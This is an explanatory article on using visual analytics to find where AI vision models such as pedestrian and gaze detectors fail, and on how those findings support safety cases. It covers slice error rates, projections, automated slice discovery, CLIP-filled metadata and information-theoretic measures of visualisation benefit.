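# Visual analytics for examining complex AI models and supporting safety arguments

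## What are visual analytics and safety arguments?

Visual analytics combines automated computation with interactive visual displays to help people reason about data. The field took shape in American counter-terrorism work in the early 2000s. Researchers now also use it to examine neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, and find out where they fail and why. A safety argument is the reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The two subjects are connected when people deciding whether a system may operate have to consider a failure found through visual analytics.

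### A detector with a good average

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path, along with the case for its safety. The system, SMIRK, was built in a driving simulator and uses a neural network to look for pedestrians in the camera image. The final test used three simulated people who had not appeared in training: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. They appeared 202,712 times, at many distances and angles, and the network found them 97.9 percent of the time. An assessor, who decides whether such a system may go into use, asks whether this result means the system is safe.

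The score is not enough to answer the question. The other 2.1 percent are false negatives, which are objects the model fails to detect. The child accounted for 4,126 of the 4,255 false negatives. The network missed the child in about 6 percent of appearances and the adults in about 0.1 percent, so the 2.1 percent average is far from the rate for either.

That result is less damning than it looks, because all but 210 of the misses happened more than 80 metres from the car. Borg and colleagues place that range outside SMIRK's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The domain covers only a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the network found 99.9 percent of pedestrians. The overall score therefore did not show that the network did worst on the child, but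 a breakdown by age alone would have suggested a danger that lay mostly outside the domain.

Average scores on real-road data can also mislead because the test data may lack important conditions. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, took 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and sorted them by conditions that worry safety engineers. Only two were night scenes, and a random draw of 200 frames contained none, so a score on that draw cannot show how a detector performs at night. Hüger also chose 200 frames by risk, and the detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5 percent of them, compared with 34.0 percent of the random draw. This comparison overstates the method's advantage and is less useful than the count of night scenes, because 634 of the 1,000 frames fell under no risky condition and so could not count. Random selection would score only about 37 percent even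 if the detector failed in all the remaining frames.

A score also depends on which pedestrians the testers leave out. The usual test on CityPersons, a standard collection of street images, counts only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rule can exclude a person directly in front of the car. The paper proposes grouping pedestrians by whether the car can still stop. For a car at 30 km/h, it adds the distance covered during 0.4 seconds of processing, the braking distance on a road with poor grip, and six metres of allowances, for a total of 22 metres. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the image. Clearly visible pedestrians above that height form a separate group, and the paper argues that missing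 one of them matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd.

Detectors can also perform differently for different groups of people. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and found a bias against people in side view, who are typically the ones crossing the road. The overall miss rate also depended on the confidence threshold. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7 percent of pedestrians when every detection counted regardless of confidence, and 61 percent when only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted.

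### Slices, and the tables they need

Pedestrians at night, children and people in side view are all slices. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a stated property. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give the arithmetic. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the model gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate on a slice $S$ is then

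$$\bar{e}|_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} e_i$$

and a weak slice is one where this rate is markedly worse than the rate on the data as a whole. The shared property does real work in the definition. Without it, one could gather up all the model's errors, call them a slice with an error rate of 100 percent, and learn nothing. "Men who are more than 90 percent hidden" is a different matter, because a developer can go and collect more images of them, and an assessor can ask how often the system will meet them.

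To find such a slice, a computer needs data on which pedestrians are men and how much of each one is visible. A bank's table of loan applicants already has columns for the properties that matter, but photographs do not. Photographs are unstructured data, like video, free text and other data whose meaning is not already held in the columns of a table, so someone has to supply the columns. The resulting table, which describes each input in terms people understand, is called descriptive metadata. *ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) presents a visual analytics tool that relies on such a table, with entries for the angle of the sun, the weather, a pedestrian's gender and the colour of their clothes. A simulator can record these entries as it draws the scene. For real photographs, either people have to do the labelling, which is slow and expensive, or another model has to estimate the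 labels.

Engineers call neural networks black boxes because the reason for a particular output is largely hidden. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) traces the problem to training. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the numbers that determine what a network does. It adjusts them to fit the data, and the result is often too complex for a person to follow. Even SMIRK's detector, which is small, has about 7.5 million of these numbers. Nobody can go through them one by one to confirm that the network will behave as its makers intended, so much of the work consists of studying inputs, outputs and patterns of failure.

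### What makes an analysis "visual analytics"

Visual analytics is usually defined as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces." The definition comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, a research agenda for the US Department of Homeland Security edited by Cook and Thomas (2005). The agenda proposed tools for intelligence staff, who faced more travel records, telephone calls and immigration files than anyone could read, some of them contradictory or deceptive. The tools were meant to help staff notice what they had not expected and reach assessments they could defend to others. The agenda set out aims and not results, but a safety assessor would recognise the aim of a defensible assessment.

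In visual analytics, the analyst, the person who uses the tool to examine a model or its data, interacts with charts as well as viewing them. A bar chart of miss rates by distance shows what its maker had already decided to compute. With a visual analytics tool, the analyst can select the tallest bar, bring up the images behind it, notice that most of them show people half out of the frame, and have the computer recalculate without those images. Such tools often use linked brushing and projections. With linked brushing, selecting points in one view highlights or filters the same items in every other view. A projection is a two- or three-dimensional picture of data that has many more dimensions; it might, for instance, place images close together when the network processes them in similar ways. The process is human-in-the-loop because the analyst's judgement changes what the computer does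 next.

Fully automated analysis leaves that judgement out of the search. Gannamaneni and colleagues' method takes a set of images, a description of the operational design domain and a record of the model's errors. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, fills in a metadata table, and a search algorithm returns a ranked list of weak slices. People choose the table's columns beforehand and read the list afterwards. The search can test combinations of properties that no analyst would have the patience to try, but it only covers properties that have a column. CLIP's labels are also unreliable for people who are far away, badly lit or partly hidden, so the method includes a correction for labelling errors.

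Researchers still disagree about how far automation can go, to some extent even within a single research group. In 2022, Haedecke, Mock and Akila wrote that an algorithm could not take over analysing a model in terms of meaning, and that an analyst could not look through every possible input. Three years later, Mock and Akila co-authored the paper on the automated method.

### Safety arguments and safety cases

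A safety case, also called an assurance case, is the document that sets out a safety argument with its claims, evidence and assumptions. The international standard that Schnitzer and colleagues quote calls it a "reasoned, auditable artefact", meaning that an outsider can check how each conclusion follows. KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards, illustrates the structure with an electrical product. The product is safe if the electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Wherever the chain stops, there has to be evidence such as a test result. A fragment of the argument for SMIRK, in simplified form, runs like this:

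- Claim: within its operational design domain, SMIRK misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians who are less than 50 metres away.
- Reasoning: the test images cover that domain and the developers did not train on them, so the miss rate in the test is a fair guide to the miss rate in use.
- Evidence: in the test, SMIRK missed 3.2 percent at that range.

The 3.2 percent miss rate is for the detector combined with a filter, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues added the filter so that the car would not brake for cones and boxes. It cuts false alarms sharply, but it also rejects some real people. Without it, the miss rate within 50 metres was 0.18 percent. According to the published counts, the filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The three pedestrian figures were tested in the same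 scenarios, so a rough calculation puts his miss rate at that range between 8 and 9 percent. The 7 percent limit applies to all pedestrians together, and on that reading SMIRK passes.

In this field, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The construction worker is a good candidate for one, because SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues closely examined the slice they considered most troublesome, children, and found that it met the limits. With the filter on, the child's miss rate within 50 metres was 0.8 percent, far below the worker's. However, in 25 simulated drives, four of them with the construction worker, the car started to brake at the first possible moment every time, so the misses may fall in frames that make little difference to braking. Checking this, and finding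 out what about him sets off the filter, requires looking at the images, because the counts show neither.

### Two claims from 2021

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) is a survey of safety methods for neural networks by researchers from the German car industry and its academic partners. In its short section on visual analytics, Elena Schulz of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems argues for using it to examine these networks and makes two claims.

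Schulz writes that automated analysis works well when a problem is well defined and its data are of manageable size. On more complex problems it may fail to give the desired result, especially with unstructured data such as images and video. People then have to apply their own knowledge to the analysis.

When a complex model needs a stringent safety argument, visual analytics also makes it possible to build that argument from steps that are "understandable for humans."

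Schulz reports no experiment for either claim, though both could be tested. The claim about automation describes the tools of 2021, and image-labelling models have improved since. It would be much weaker if automated searches found the same weaknesses as analysts, about as reliably and with less labour. The claim about understandable steps is harder to define precisely, because the analyst who explored the data and the assessor who reads the safety case are usually different people, and a step that one finds clear may confuse the other. A step can also be easy to understand but wrong. For example, SMIRK's results table lists the construction worker's misses under "males". The claim that the filter tends to reject men is easy to understand, but he was the only man in the test, so the results don't support it.

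## How does visual analytics join automated analysis to an interactive display?

Visual analytics works in cycles. The computer runs the model and summarises the results, the analyst selects something odd in the summary, and the computer recalculates for that selection alone. The analyst then proposes an explanation and tests it, which usually starts another cycle.

### One cycle with 10,000 pedestrians

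Suppose a detector misses 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in its test images, or 5 percent. The tool holds a table with one row per pedestrian. The columns record metadata, such as the time of day, the clothing and the distance from the car, and whether the detector missed the person. The tool then draws a bar chart of miss rates for each property.

The charts first show that the detector misses 10.8 percent of pedestrians at night and 4.4 percent by day, a difference worth checking but not surprising. It misses 6.1 percent of pedestrians in dark clothing and 4.5 percent of those in other clothing. When the analyst clicks on the bar for night, the clothing chart redraws to show only the 1,000 nighttime pedestrians, and the bar for dark clothing rises to 30 percent. Clicking on that bar as well leaves 200 pedestrians, 60 of whom the detector missed.

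| Group | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dark clothing | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Night, other clothing | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Day, dark clothing | 3,000 | 135 | 4.5% |
| Day, other clothing | 6,000 | 257 | 4.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The detector misses about 4.5 percent of the other 9,800 pedestrians. The weak slice is so small that lowering its miss rate to match would only reduce the overall rate from 5 to 4.5 percent. The slice didn't stand out in the separate charts for time and clothing either, because most people in dark clothing appeared by day and most people at night weren't wearing dark clothing.

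A 5 percent miss rate would give about ten misses in 200 pedestrians, so 60 is far more than chance would produce. The cause isn't clear from the count alone, so the analyst opens the 60 images and sees that most of the figures are barely distinguishable from the road behind them. This suggests that the detector fails when contrast is low, but it may instead have missed the people in dark clothing because they were farther away.

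The table can help test whether distance explains the misses instead. The analyst compares people at the same distance, and if dark clothing at night still goes with a far higher miss rate, distance cannot be the full explanation. To test the contrast hypothesis, the analyst lightens the clothing in the same images and runs the detector again. If low contrast is the cause, many of the misses should disappear. The analyst also needs to test the hypothesis on new images, because the original data suggested it and anyone who checks enough combinations will eventually find one with a high miss rate by chance.

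*The Visual Analytics Process*, a guide from the European research project VisMaster, says that users who begin by exploring the display have to confirm their hypotheses with automated analysis. Existing tools are weaker on this step. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 60 papers in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* and asked for more tools that support confirmation and "what-if" tests, in which the analyst changes the input or the inside of the model and watches the output.

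### How the views stay connected

The charts in the example are coordinated views, meaning separate displays of the same table. Clicking on a bar is a simple case of linked brushing, and for the computer it amounts to a filter on the table's rows. After the two clicks, the selection is

$$B = \{\, i : \text{time}_i = \text{night and clothing}_i = \text{dark} \,\}$$

and every view recalculates its summary over $B$. The miss rate over $B$ is the slice error rate defined earlier, so the analyst has specified a slice without writing a query. Some tools hide the unselected rows. Others grey them out, which leaves less room for detail but keeps the comparison with everyone else on the screen.

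Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, described the basic search task in much the same way, as selecting all items that have certain values of certain attributes. One of his examples, FilmFinder, plotted films as points. Users could pick a film's director in the details window to see only that director's films. Shneiderman wanted such displays to update in under 100 milliseconds, even with tens of thousands of items. People learn what a control does by seeing its effect, and a long delay obscures the connection. Selection is still widely used in the field. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, found it in 90.2 percent of 184 systems.

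Without a clothing column, the analyst would have seen a somewhat high miss rate at night but not the 30 percent. Projections and clustering are another way to find such patterns, because they can group images without descriptive metadata.

### How a computer makes projections and clusters

As a neural network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, which La Rosa and colleagues call the image's latent vector for that layer. The vector from the last layer before the output is especially interesting because the network computes its prediction directly from it. A latent vector may have hundreds of entries, so a projection reduces them to two or three coordinates that can be plotted on a screen.

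Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the simplest common method. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, and then, at right angles to it, the direction with the most remaining variation. Let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$, $\bar{x}$ the average vector, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the two directions, each of length one. The image's position on the screen is

$$\big(u_1 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}),\; u_2 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big).$$

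The result is like a shadow on a wall. Two images that differ only in some third direction land on the same spot.

Another method, t-SNE, aims to keep neighbours together. It converts the distances between the original vectors into probabilities $p_{ij}$, which are high for close pairs and almost zero for distant ones. It then places the points on a plane, computes similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ from their distances there, and moves the points in small steps to reduce

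$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Separating true neighbours adds much more to it than placing unrelated points side by side. The gaps between distant groups in a t-SNE picture therefore mean little, and the axes have no meaning of their own. UMAP, a popular alternative, builds a network of nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones stay close.

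t-SNE pictures of a network's internal activity are so common that Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, put one into their made-up description of a typical project. An analyst who has such a picture of the pedestrian images can colour the misses red, draw a loop around a dense red patch and look at the images inside. At this point the selection is only a list of rows. It becomes a slice in the sense used here once the analyst can state what the images share, perhaps reflections from a wet road, and add that property to the table as a column. A patch on the screen may also be an artefact, since squeezing many dimensions into two always risks distorting some distances.

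Clustering algorithms group items automatically. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses how many seed points to use. The algorithm assigns each item to its nearest seed, moves each seed to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Different numbers of seeds can produce different groups from the same data. As with a group circled by hand, someone still has to look at each group and work out what its members have in common.

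### From "overview first" to "analyse first"

Shneiderman summed up good practice in a rule he had rediscovered in ten projects: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He added that users should be able to see relationships among items, go back through the history of their actions, and extract a selection for use elsewhere. Most prototypes of the time, he noted, kept no history. That would be a serious gap for a safety assessor, because nobody could retrace how an analyst reached a particular slice of the data.

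The rule works only if the computer can draw a useful overview of the raw data, which it can do for small collections. In *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis*, Keim, Mansmann and colleagues point out that data sets often exceed the number of pixels on a display by several orders of magnitude. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels, so a billion records would leave nearly 500 for each pixel. Data sets also grow much faster than screens, so overviews have to leave out more and more.

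Keim's group therefore proposed a different rule, usually dated to 2008. It appears in *Visual Analytics*, by Keim, Mansmann and colleagues, as "Analyse First - Show the Important - Zoom, Filter and Analyse Further - Details on Demand." Computation now comes before the first picture and again after each selection. Their example is a team watching a computer network for attacks, and they write its steps as a chain:

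$$S' \to h' \to v' \to v'' \to h'' \to i'$$

Here $S'$ is the traffic recorded by four sensors, after the computer has cleaned, merged and filtered it. An algorithm searches the traffic for security incidents and produces a hypothesis, $h'$. The tool draws the hypothesis as a picture, $v'$, and the analyst adjusts the settings until a new picture, $v''$, links the incidents to two source networks. The computer then looks for other networks with similar incidents, $h''$. The result leads the analyst to the conclusion, $i'$, that a worm is trying to get in from 25 source networks. Repeating the steps later shows that the worm has spread.

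Besides its size, raw data can be hard to visualize because the things an analyst needs to see must first be computed from it. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in another chapter titled *Visual Analytics*, show a plot of a large number of GPS positions that is an unreadable tangle. They then changed the unit of analysis from positions to places. A database query found where the moving objects had stopped, and clustering grouped the stops into frequently visited places. The tool put these places on a map, with charts of the visits by hour and by weekday, so that an analyst could work out the role of each place.

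"Show the important" requires someone to decide in advance what counts as important. In the pedestrian example, a tool that ranks the four groups by number of misses puts ordinary clothing by day first, with 257, and dark clothing at night third, with 60. If it ranks them by miss rate, dark clothing at night comes first. An analyst who sees only the top of the list gets a different picture of the same detector depending on which ranking a programmer chose. Shneiderman's overview avoids this problem when the data are small enough to draw.

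Analysing data before displaying it conflicts with the need for speed. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues want the display to refresh within 100 milliseconds, but standard methods such as clustering can take hours on large data sets. They suggest running heavy calculations in the background and using algorithms that give up some quality to run faster.

Keim's group also recommends leaving people out of the analysis when a computer can find the best answer, or a good estimate of it, on its own, because that is more efficient. The constructed example is close to such a case. With columns for time and clothing in the table, a program could check every pair of properties and report the weak slice in seconds. The analyst was more useful afterwards, in looking at the images, suspecting that contrast was the cause, and considering distance as another possible explanation.

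### Findings, insights and knowledge

The rules of Shneiderman and Keim describe what happens on the screen. *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014) added an account of the analyst's reasoning. Its model has three nested loops.

In the exploration loop, the analyst acts on the data, the model or the chart, sees how the tool responds, and decides what to do next. In the verification loop, the analyst guides this exploration with a hypothesis, looking for observations that would support or contradict it. In the outermost loop, knowledge generation, the analyst uses what is already known to form hypotheses and decides whether the evidence is good enough to add to that knowledge. Analysts move between the loops constantly, often with several hypotheses in play, and may find something they weren't looking for.

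Each loop produces a different kind of result. A finding is an interesting observation made with the tool, such as the bar for dark clothing rising to 30 percent. Someone who knows nothing about driving could notice this. The absence of an expected pattern is also a finding. An insight is the analyst's interpretation of a finding in terms of the real problem, for example that the detector may overlook people in dark coats on unlit roads. Knowledge, in this model, is "justified belief", meaning an insight with enough evidence for the analyst to trust it. When the evidence is weak, the analyst returns the insight to the verification loop as a hypothesis.

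The SMIRK results described earlier show why the distinction is useful, since a report could state a finding and two interpretations of it in the same confident tone. The finding is the filter's extra misses of the construction worker. One interpretation is that the filter tends to reject men, which this test cannot establish as knowledge. A safer interpretation is that something about this figure's appearance sets off the filter, though an analyst would still have to find out what.

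Sacha and colleagues add that trust in a conclusion depends on how the analyst reached it. People may trust the result of a statistical test more than a pattern somebody noticed in a chart, and judging a conclusion properly means reviewing the entire process, starting with how the data were gathered. The work also needs someone who knows the subject, because a visual analytics specialist without that knowledge can produce insights about the data but not about the world.

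The model describes analysis, and the evidence for it is modest. Sacha and colleagues applied it to four existing tools and noted which loops each one supported. Knime, a program for building data-mining pipelines, was excellent for preparing data and building models but had no dedicated place to organise findings or connect them to hypotheses. Jigsaw, a tool for exploring collections of documents, let users arrange and annotate saved views, but only by hand. The comparison did not test whether analysts with better support reach better conclusions. Sacha and colleagues say that evaluating the reasoning in detail would take a study with expert users.

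### Who steers the analysis

Users can guide the automated analysis. In Jigsaw, they can choose documents as seeds, and the program builds clusters around them. A safety engineer could similarly choose a few images of pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars and ask for more like them, which would make the engineer's idea of what belongs together part of the calculation.

The computer can also guide the user. HARVEST, another of the tools in the comparison, records what analysts do, recommends charts and ranks their notes by relevance to what they are doing. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues suggest that if someone keeps returning to one part of the data, a tool could move that part to the centre of the display and take it into account when clustering. *The Human is the Loop* (Endert, Hossain and colleagues, 2014) recommends that designers start from the way analysts already work and fit the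 computation into it, instead of calling on people when an algorithm needs input.

Automated suggestions can help novices who are overwhelmed by a menu and spare experts tedious navigation, but they can also interrupt so often that people stop exploring. Asking a computer to point out what is surprising raises a more fundamental problem, because surprise depends on what the analyst expected, and the tool usually has no record of that. Suggestions based on past clicks might even reinforce an analyst's mistaken theory.

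Sacha and colleagues think automation becomes harder from one loop to the next. Computers can suggest actions and detect patterns, but in the verification loop they mostly help by recording and organising results, and the step from insight to knowledge cannot be automated. This last claim follows from how Sacha and colleagues define knowledge, as something an analyst comes to hold, so better software could never refute it. Experiments can still show whether a program gathers evidence and tests a hypothesis as well as a person does.

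### The cost-benefit ratio

Every step in the cycle throws information away. The 5 percent average discards almost everything about the 10,000 pedestrians, and the bar charts discard somewhat less. Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, proposed a formula for when such a loss is worthwhile:

$$\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{cost}} = \frac{\text{alphabet compression} - \text{potential distortion}}{\text{cost}} = \frac{H(Z_s) - H(Z_{s+1}) - D_{KL}(Z'_s \,\|\, Z_s)}{C}$$

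An "alphabet" is the set of all the forms that the data could take at some stage, each with its probability. $Z_s$ is the alphabet before a step and $Z_{s+1}$ the alphabet after it. $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Alphabet compression is the drop in entropy from one stage to the next, or how much the step narrows down the possibilities. Potential distortion measures the error people make when they try to reconstruct the original data from the output. $Z'_s$ is their reconstruction, and the formula compares it with the original using the same divergence that t-SNE reduces, with base-2 logarithms so that the result is in bits. Cost, $C$, is ideally the energy that the computer and the person use, with time or money as a practical substitute.

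Chen and Golan illustrate compression with share prices. An hour of prices, updated every five seconds and stored as 32-bit numbers, has a maximum entropy of 23,040 bits. Averaging by the minute reduces this to 1,920 bits. A line chart on which the eye can distinguish 128 levels reduces it to 420 bits, and a description by ten features such as "rising" or "volatile" reduces it to 30. The decision to buy, sell or hold has less than two bits. A trader needs all these steps because the raw prices are too much data to act on directly.

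Simplifying a display also risks distortion. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (Chen, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a metro map with two stations and three possible routes between them. The simplified map always shows a straight line, and nearly all viewers assume that the real route is straight. If the three routes are equally likely, compression is 1.585 bits, distortion is 1.562, and the benefit is a negligible 0.023 bits. If the real route is straight 90 percent of the time, compression is only 0.569 bits, but distortion falls to 0.138 and the benefit rises to 0.431. The map and the viewers' guesses are the same in both cases, but the simplification helps more in the second because the viewers' assumption is more often correct.

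The same calculation shows where the detector's average misleads. A reader who knows only the 5 percent figure would give every pedestrian a 5 percent chance of being missed. For dark clothing at night the true figure is 30 percent, and the distortion per pedestrian is

$$0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.30} + 0.95 \log_2 \frac{0.95}{0.70} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

For the 98 percent of pedestrians outside the weak slice, whose true rate is about 4.5 percent, the error from using the average is roughly 0.0004 bits. The average is an excellent summary for them but a poor one for the 200 pedestrians in the weak slice. A chart split by time and clothing takes slightly longer to read but removes most of the error.

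The ratio also gives a reason for having a person in the loop. In a closed chain of calculations, where each step uses only the output of the one before, no step can add information about the original data. Interaction lets an analyst add knowledge from outside the chain. For example, an analyst who knows that people wear darker coats in winter can use that fact to choose the next calculation, even though it isn't in the table. Knowledge also helps people compensate for what a simplification loses. Chen, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues asked participants to estimate walking times from the London Underground map, which distorts distances and was not designed for that use. Many did rather well, including some who had hardly used the Underground.

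Quantifying a real analysis is much harder. Measuring a computer's energy use is becoming practical, but measuring the energy a person spends thinking is usually not feasible. Time is a crude substitute because a quick glance and a minute of hard concentration also differ in effort. Distortion depends on what viewers believe, so researchers have to ask them, and the answer for one group may not hold for another. The divergence can also grow without limit. When almost every real route on the metro map takes a detour that viewers do not expect, the formula gives a distortion of 9.9 bits, although the maximum uncertainty about three routes is under 1.6 bits. Chen and colleagues sought a bounded replacement, and noted that the field had no standard way to measure the benefit of a visualisation or the knowledge that viewers bring to it.

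For now, the ratio is more useful for explaining why a display works than for predicting which of two displays will work better. Its unit, the bit, is also a poor fit for safety, because a bit counts the same whether it concerns a pedestrian ten metres from the car or one two hundred metres away. A display could therefore score well while making the most important cases hard to see.

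## Why does unstructured data call for human reasoning?

The argument for involving people starts from the fact that computers store images as numbers. A colour photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers that record the amounts of red, green and blue at each point, and none of them stands for "child" or "dusk". In the survey by Houben and colleagues, Schulz reasons that a computer can analyse such data only after it has been transformed into a structured form, such as a table of descriptive metadata.

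A table that describes an image leaves out most of it, so someone has to choose the columns. A street scene could become a row listing the weather, the time of day and each pedestrian's age, or a row listing the shop signs and the makes of the parked cars. Both rows could be accurate, but only the first would help an analyst find out whether a detector misses children in the rain. Whoever chooses the columns needs knowledge of the world, for instance that rain lowers contrast and that parked cars can hide a child, and has to judge which errors are more harmful, since missing a child is worse than missing a shop sign.

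Text raises the same problem, although people can read it directly. A table of customer emails may have columns for date and language but none for sarcasm. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for comparing language models, notes that testers often cannot know in advance which groups of texts matter, and that metadata helps only if it contains the right categories.

All this shows that the analysis needs knowledge from outside the pixels, but not that a person must supply it. Language models now supply some of this knowledge, so researchers can test how much of the argument for human reasoning still holds.

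### Too many images and too many properties

Haedecke and colleagues, who built ScrutinAI, describe two scaling problems. Visual scalability concerns the number of images. Looking once at all 202,712 pedestrian appearances in the SMIRK test would take about 280 hours at five seconds each. Semantic scalability concerns the number of properties that might explain a failure. Performance usually depends on several of them together, and Haedecke and colleagues call finding the ones that matter "far from trivial."

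Suppose a table has twelve attributes, such as weather and clothing, and each attribute has four possible values. The number of slices that an analyst can define with one, two or three attributes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \binom{12}{k} 4^k = 48 + 1{,}056 + 14{,}080 = 15{,}184.$$

| Attributes used | Ways to choose them | Combinations of values | Slices | Average size, out of 10,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
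| One | 12 | 4 | 48 | 2,500 |
| Two | 66 | 16 | 1,056 | 625 |
| Three | 220 | 64 | 14,080 | 156 |

A person spending one minute on each slice would need 253 hours, while a computer can calculate all the error rates in seconds. The slices also shrink quickly, and with so many small ones, some will look weak by chance. Gannamaneni and colleagues limited their searches to two attributes at a time, which would leave 1,104 slices in this example. This would include dark clothing at night, but not children in dark clothing at night.

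Computation therefore deals with much of the visual problem but helps less with the semantic one, because the slices are counted from twelve attributes that are already given. A computer could handle the 4,420 slices that a thirteenth attribute would add without much difficulty, but thinking of that attribute is harder.

### HUDD: sorting the errors before anyone looks

One early response was to have a computer group the errors without any metadata and to ask people only what each group had in common. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed such a method, called HUDD, with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring drivers. One of the networks they examined takes a picture of an eye and assigns the gaze to one of eight directions. The analysis has five steps:

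1. Run the network on the test images and keep those it gets wrong.
2. For each error, trace the output back through the network and score how much each neuron contributed. The scores for one layer form a heatmap, which here is a table of numbers.
3. Rescale the heatmaps and measure the distance between every pair of images $a$ and $b$ at layer $L$:

$$d_L(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(\tilde{H}^L_a[i,j] - \tilde{H}^L_b[i,j]\big)^2}$$

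4. Start with each image in its own cluster and keep merging the clusters that are most alike. A rule then picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting gains little, and the layer whose clusters are tightest.
5. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they share.

HUDD is based on the idea that when a network gets two images wrong for the same reason, similar neurons are responsible. HUDD sorted the gaze network's 5,371 errors into 16 clusters. An engineer who looked at five images from each cluster would see 80, or 1.5 percent of the errors. Across six networks, this share ranged from 1.5 to 22.8 percent. Fahmy and colleagues assumed that five images would be enough and did not time any engineers, so the actual saving is unknown.

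They checked the clusters on simulated images, for which they knew the settings used to generate each image. Beforehand, they listed settings likely to cause errors, such as a gaze on the border between two directions. Depending on the network, 57 to 88 percent of the clusters closely matched one of these settings.

Two of the other clusters, from a network that estimates head position, contained faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked. A person could identify this property by looking at the pictures, but a search of the metadata would have missed it because the table had no column for teeth.

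Another cluster, from the gaze network, contained eyes looking straight ahead. None of the network's eight directions was "straight ahead", so every label it could output for these images was wrong. More training on the same eight classes would not have fixed this, so the engineers needed to add a ninth. The algorithm had grouped the images, but someone who knew what the system was for had to recognise the fault in the labels.

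### How automatic slice discovery works

HUDD relies on an engineer to describe each cluster. Later methods, called slice discovery methods, automate that step too. They take a trained model and labelled images, and return groups of similar images on which the model does badly. Domino, a 2022 method, is a common point of comparison, and *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, summarises how it works.

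Domino first converts each image into a vector with a model such as CLIP. CLIP also converts text into vectors and places a photograph of a dog near the words "a photo of a dog". Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds. The fit uses both the images' vectors and the tested model's predictions. Two images tend to land in the same slice if they look alike and the tested model gets them wrong in the same way.

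To name a slice, Domino compares it with a long list of candidate phrases. If $s$ is a vector representing the slice and $t$ is the vector for a phrase, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(s,t) = \frac{s \cdot t}{\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

and the phrase with the highest value becomes the description.

Gannamaneni and colleagues found Domino's descriptions too generic to act on when they ran it on a network that had to recognise the people in 202,599 celebrity portraits. Human labels showed that the six weakest slices all involved hats, apparently because the network often classified the image by the hat instead of the wearer. Domino's top slice contained 64 percent of the network's misses, probably too many to share one cause.

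In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to using one model to explain another's errors. The explaining model can describe the images, but it has no access to how the tested model reached its answer, so a fluent description may give the wrong cause. They instead examine concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then use only those concepts to predict, say, a melanoma. If changing one predicted concept changes the diagnosis, that concept mattered. This ties the explanation closely to the error, but the method needs a model built in this way and a list of concepts to train it on, so it can't be used on an ordinary pedestrian detector, which has no concept layer to alter.

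### Machines that fill in the table

Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to fill in the metadata table, then checked 60 images for each attribute in two road datasets and one rail dataset. CLIP was right 95 to 99 percent of the time when it labelled a pedestrian "adult", but only 42 to 69 percent of the time when it used the label "young". In the rail dataset, it found only 55 percent of the construction workers, and 65 percent of the people it labelled as construction workers were labelled correctly.

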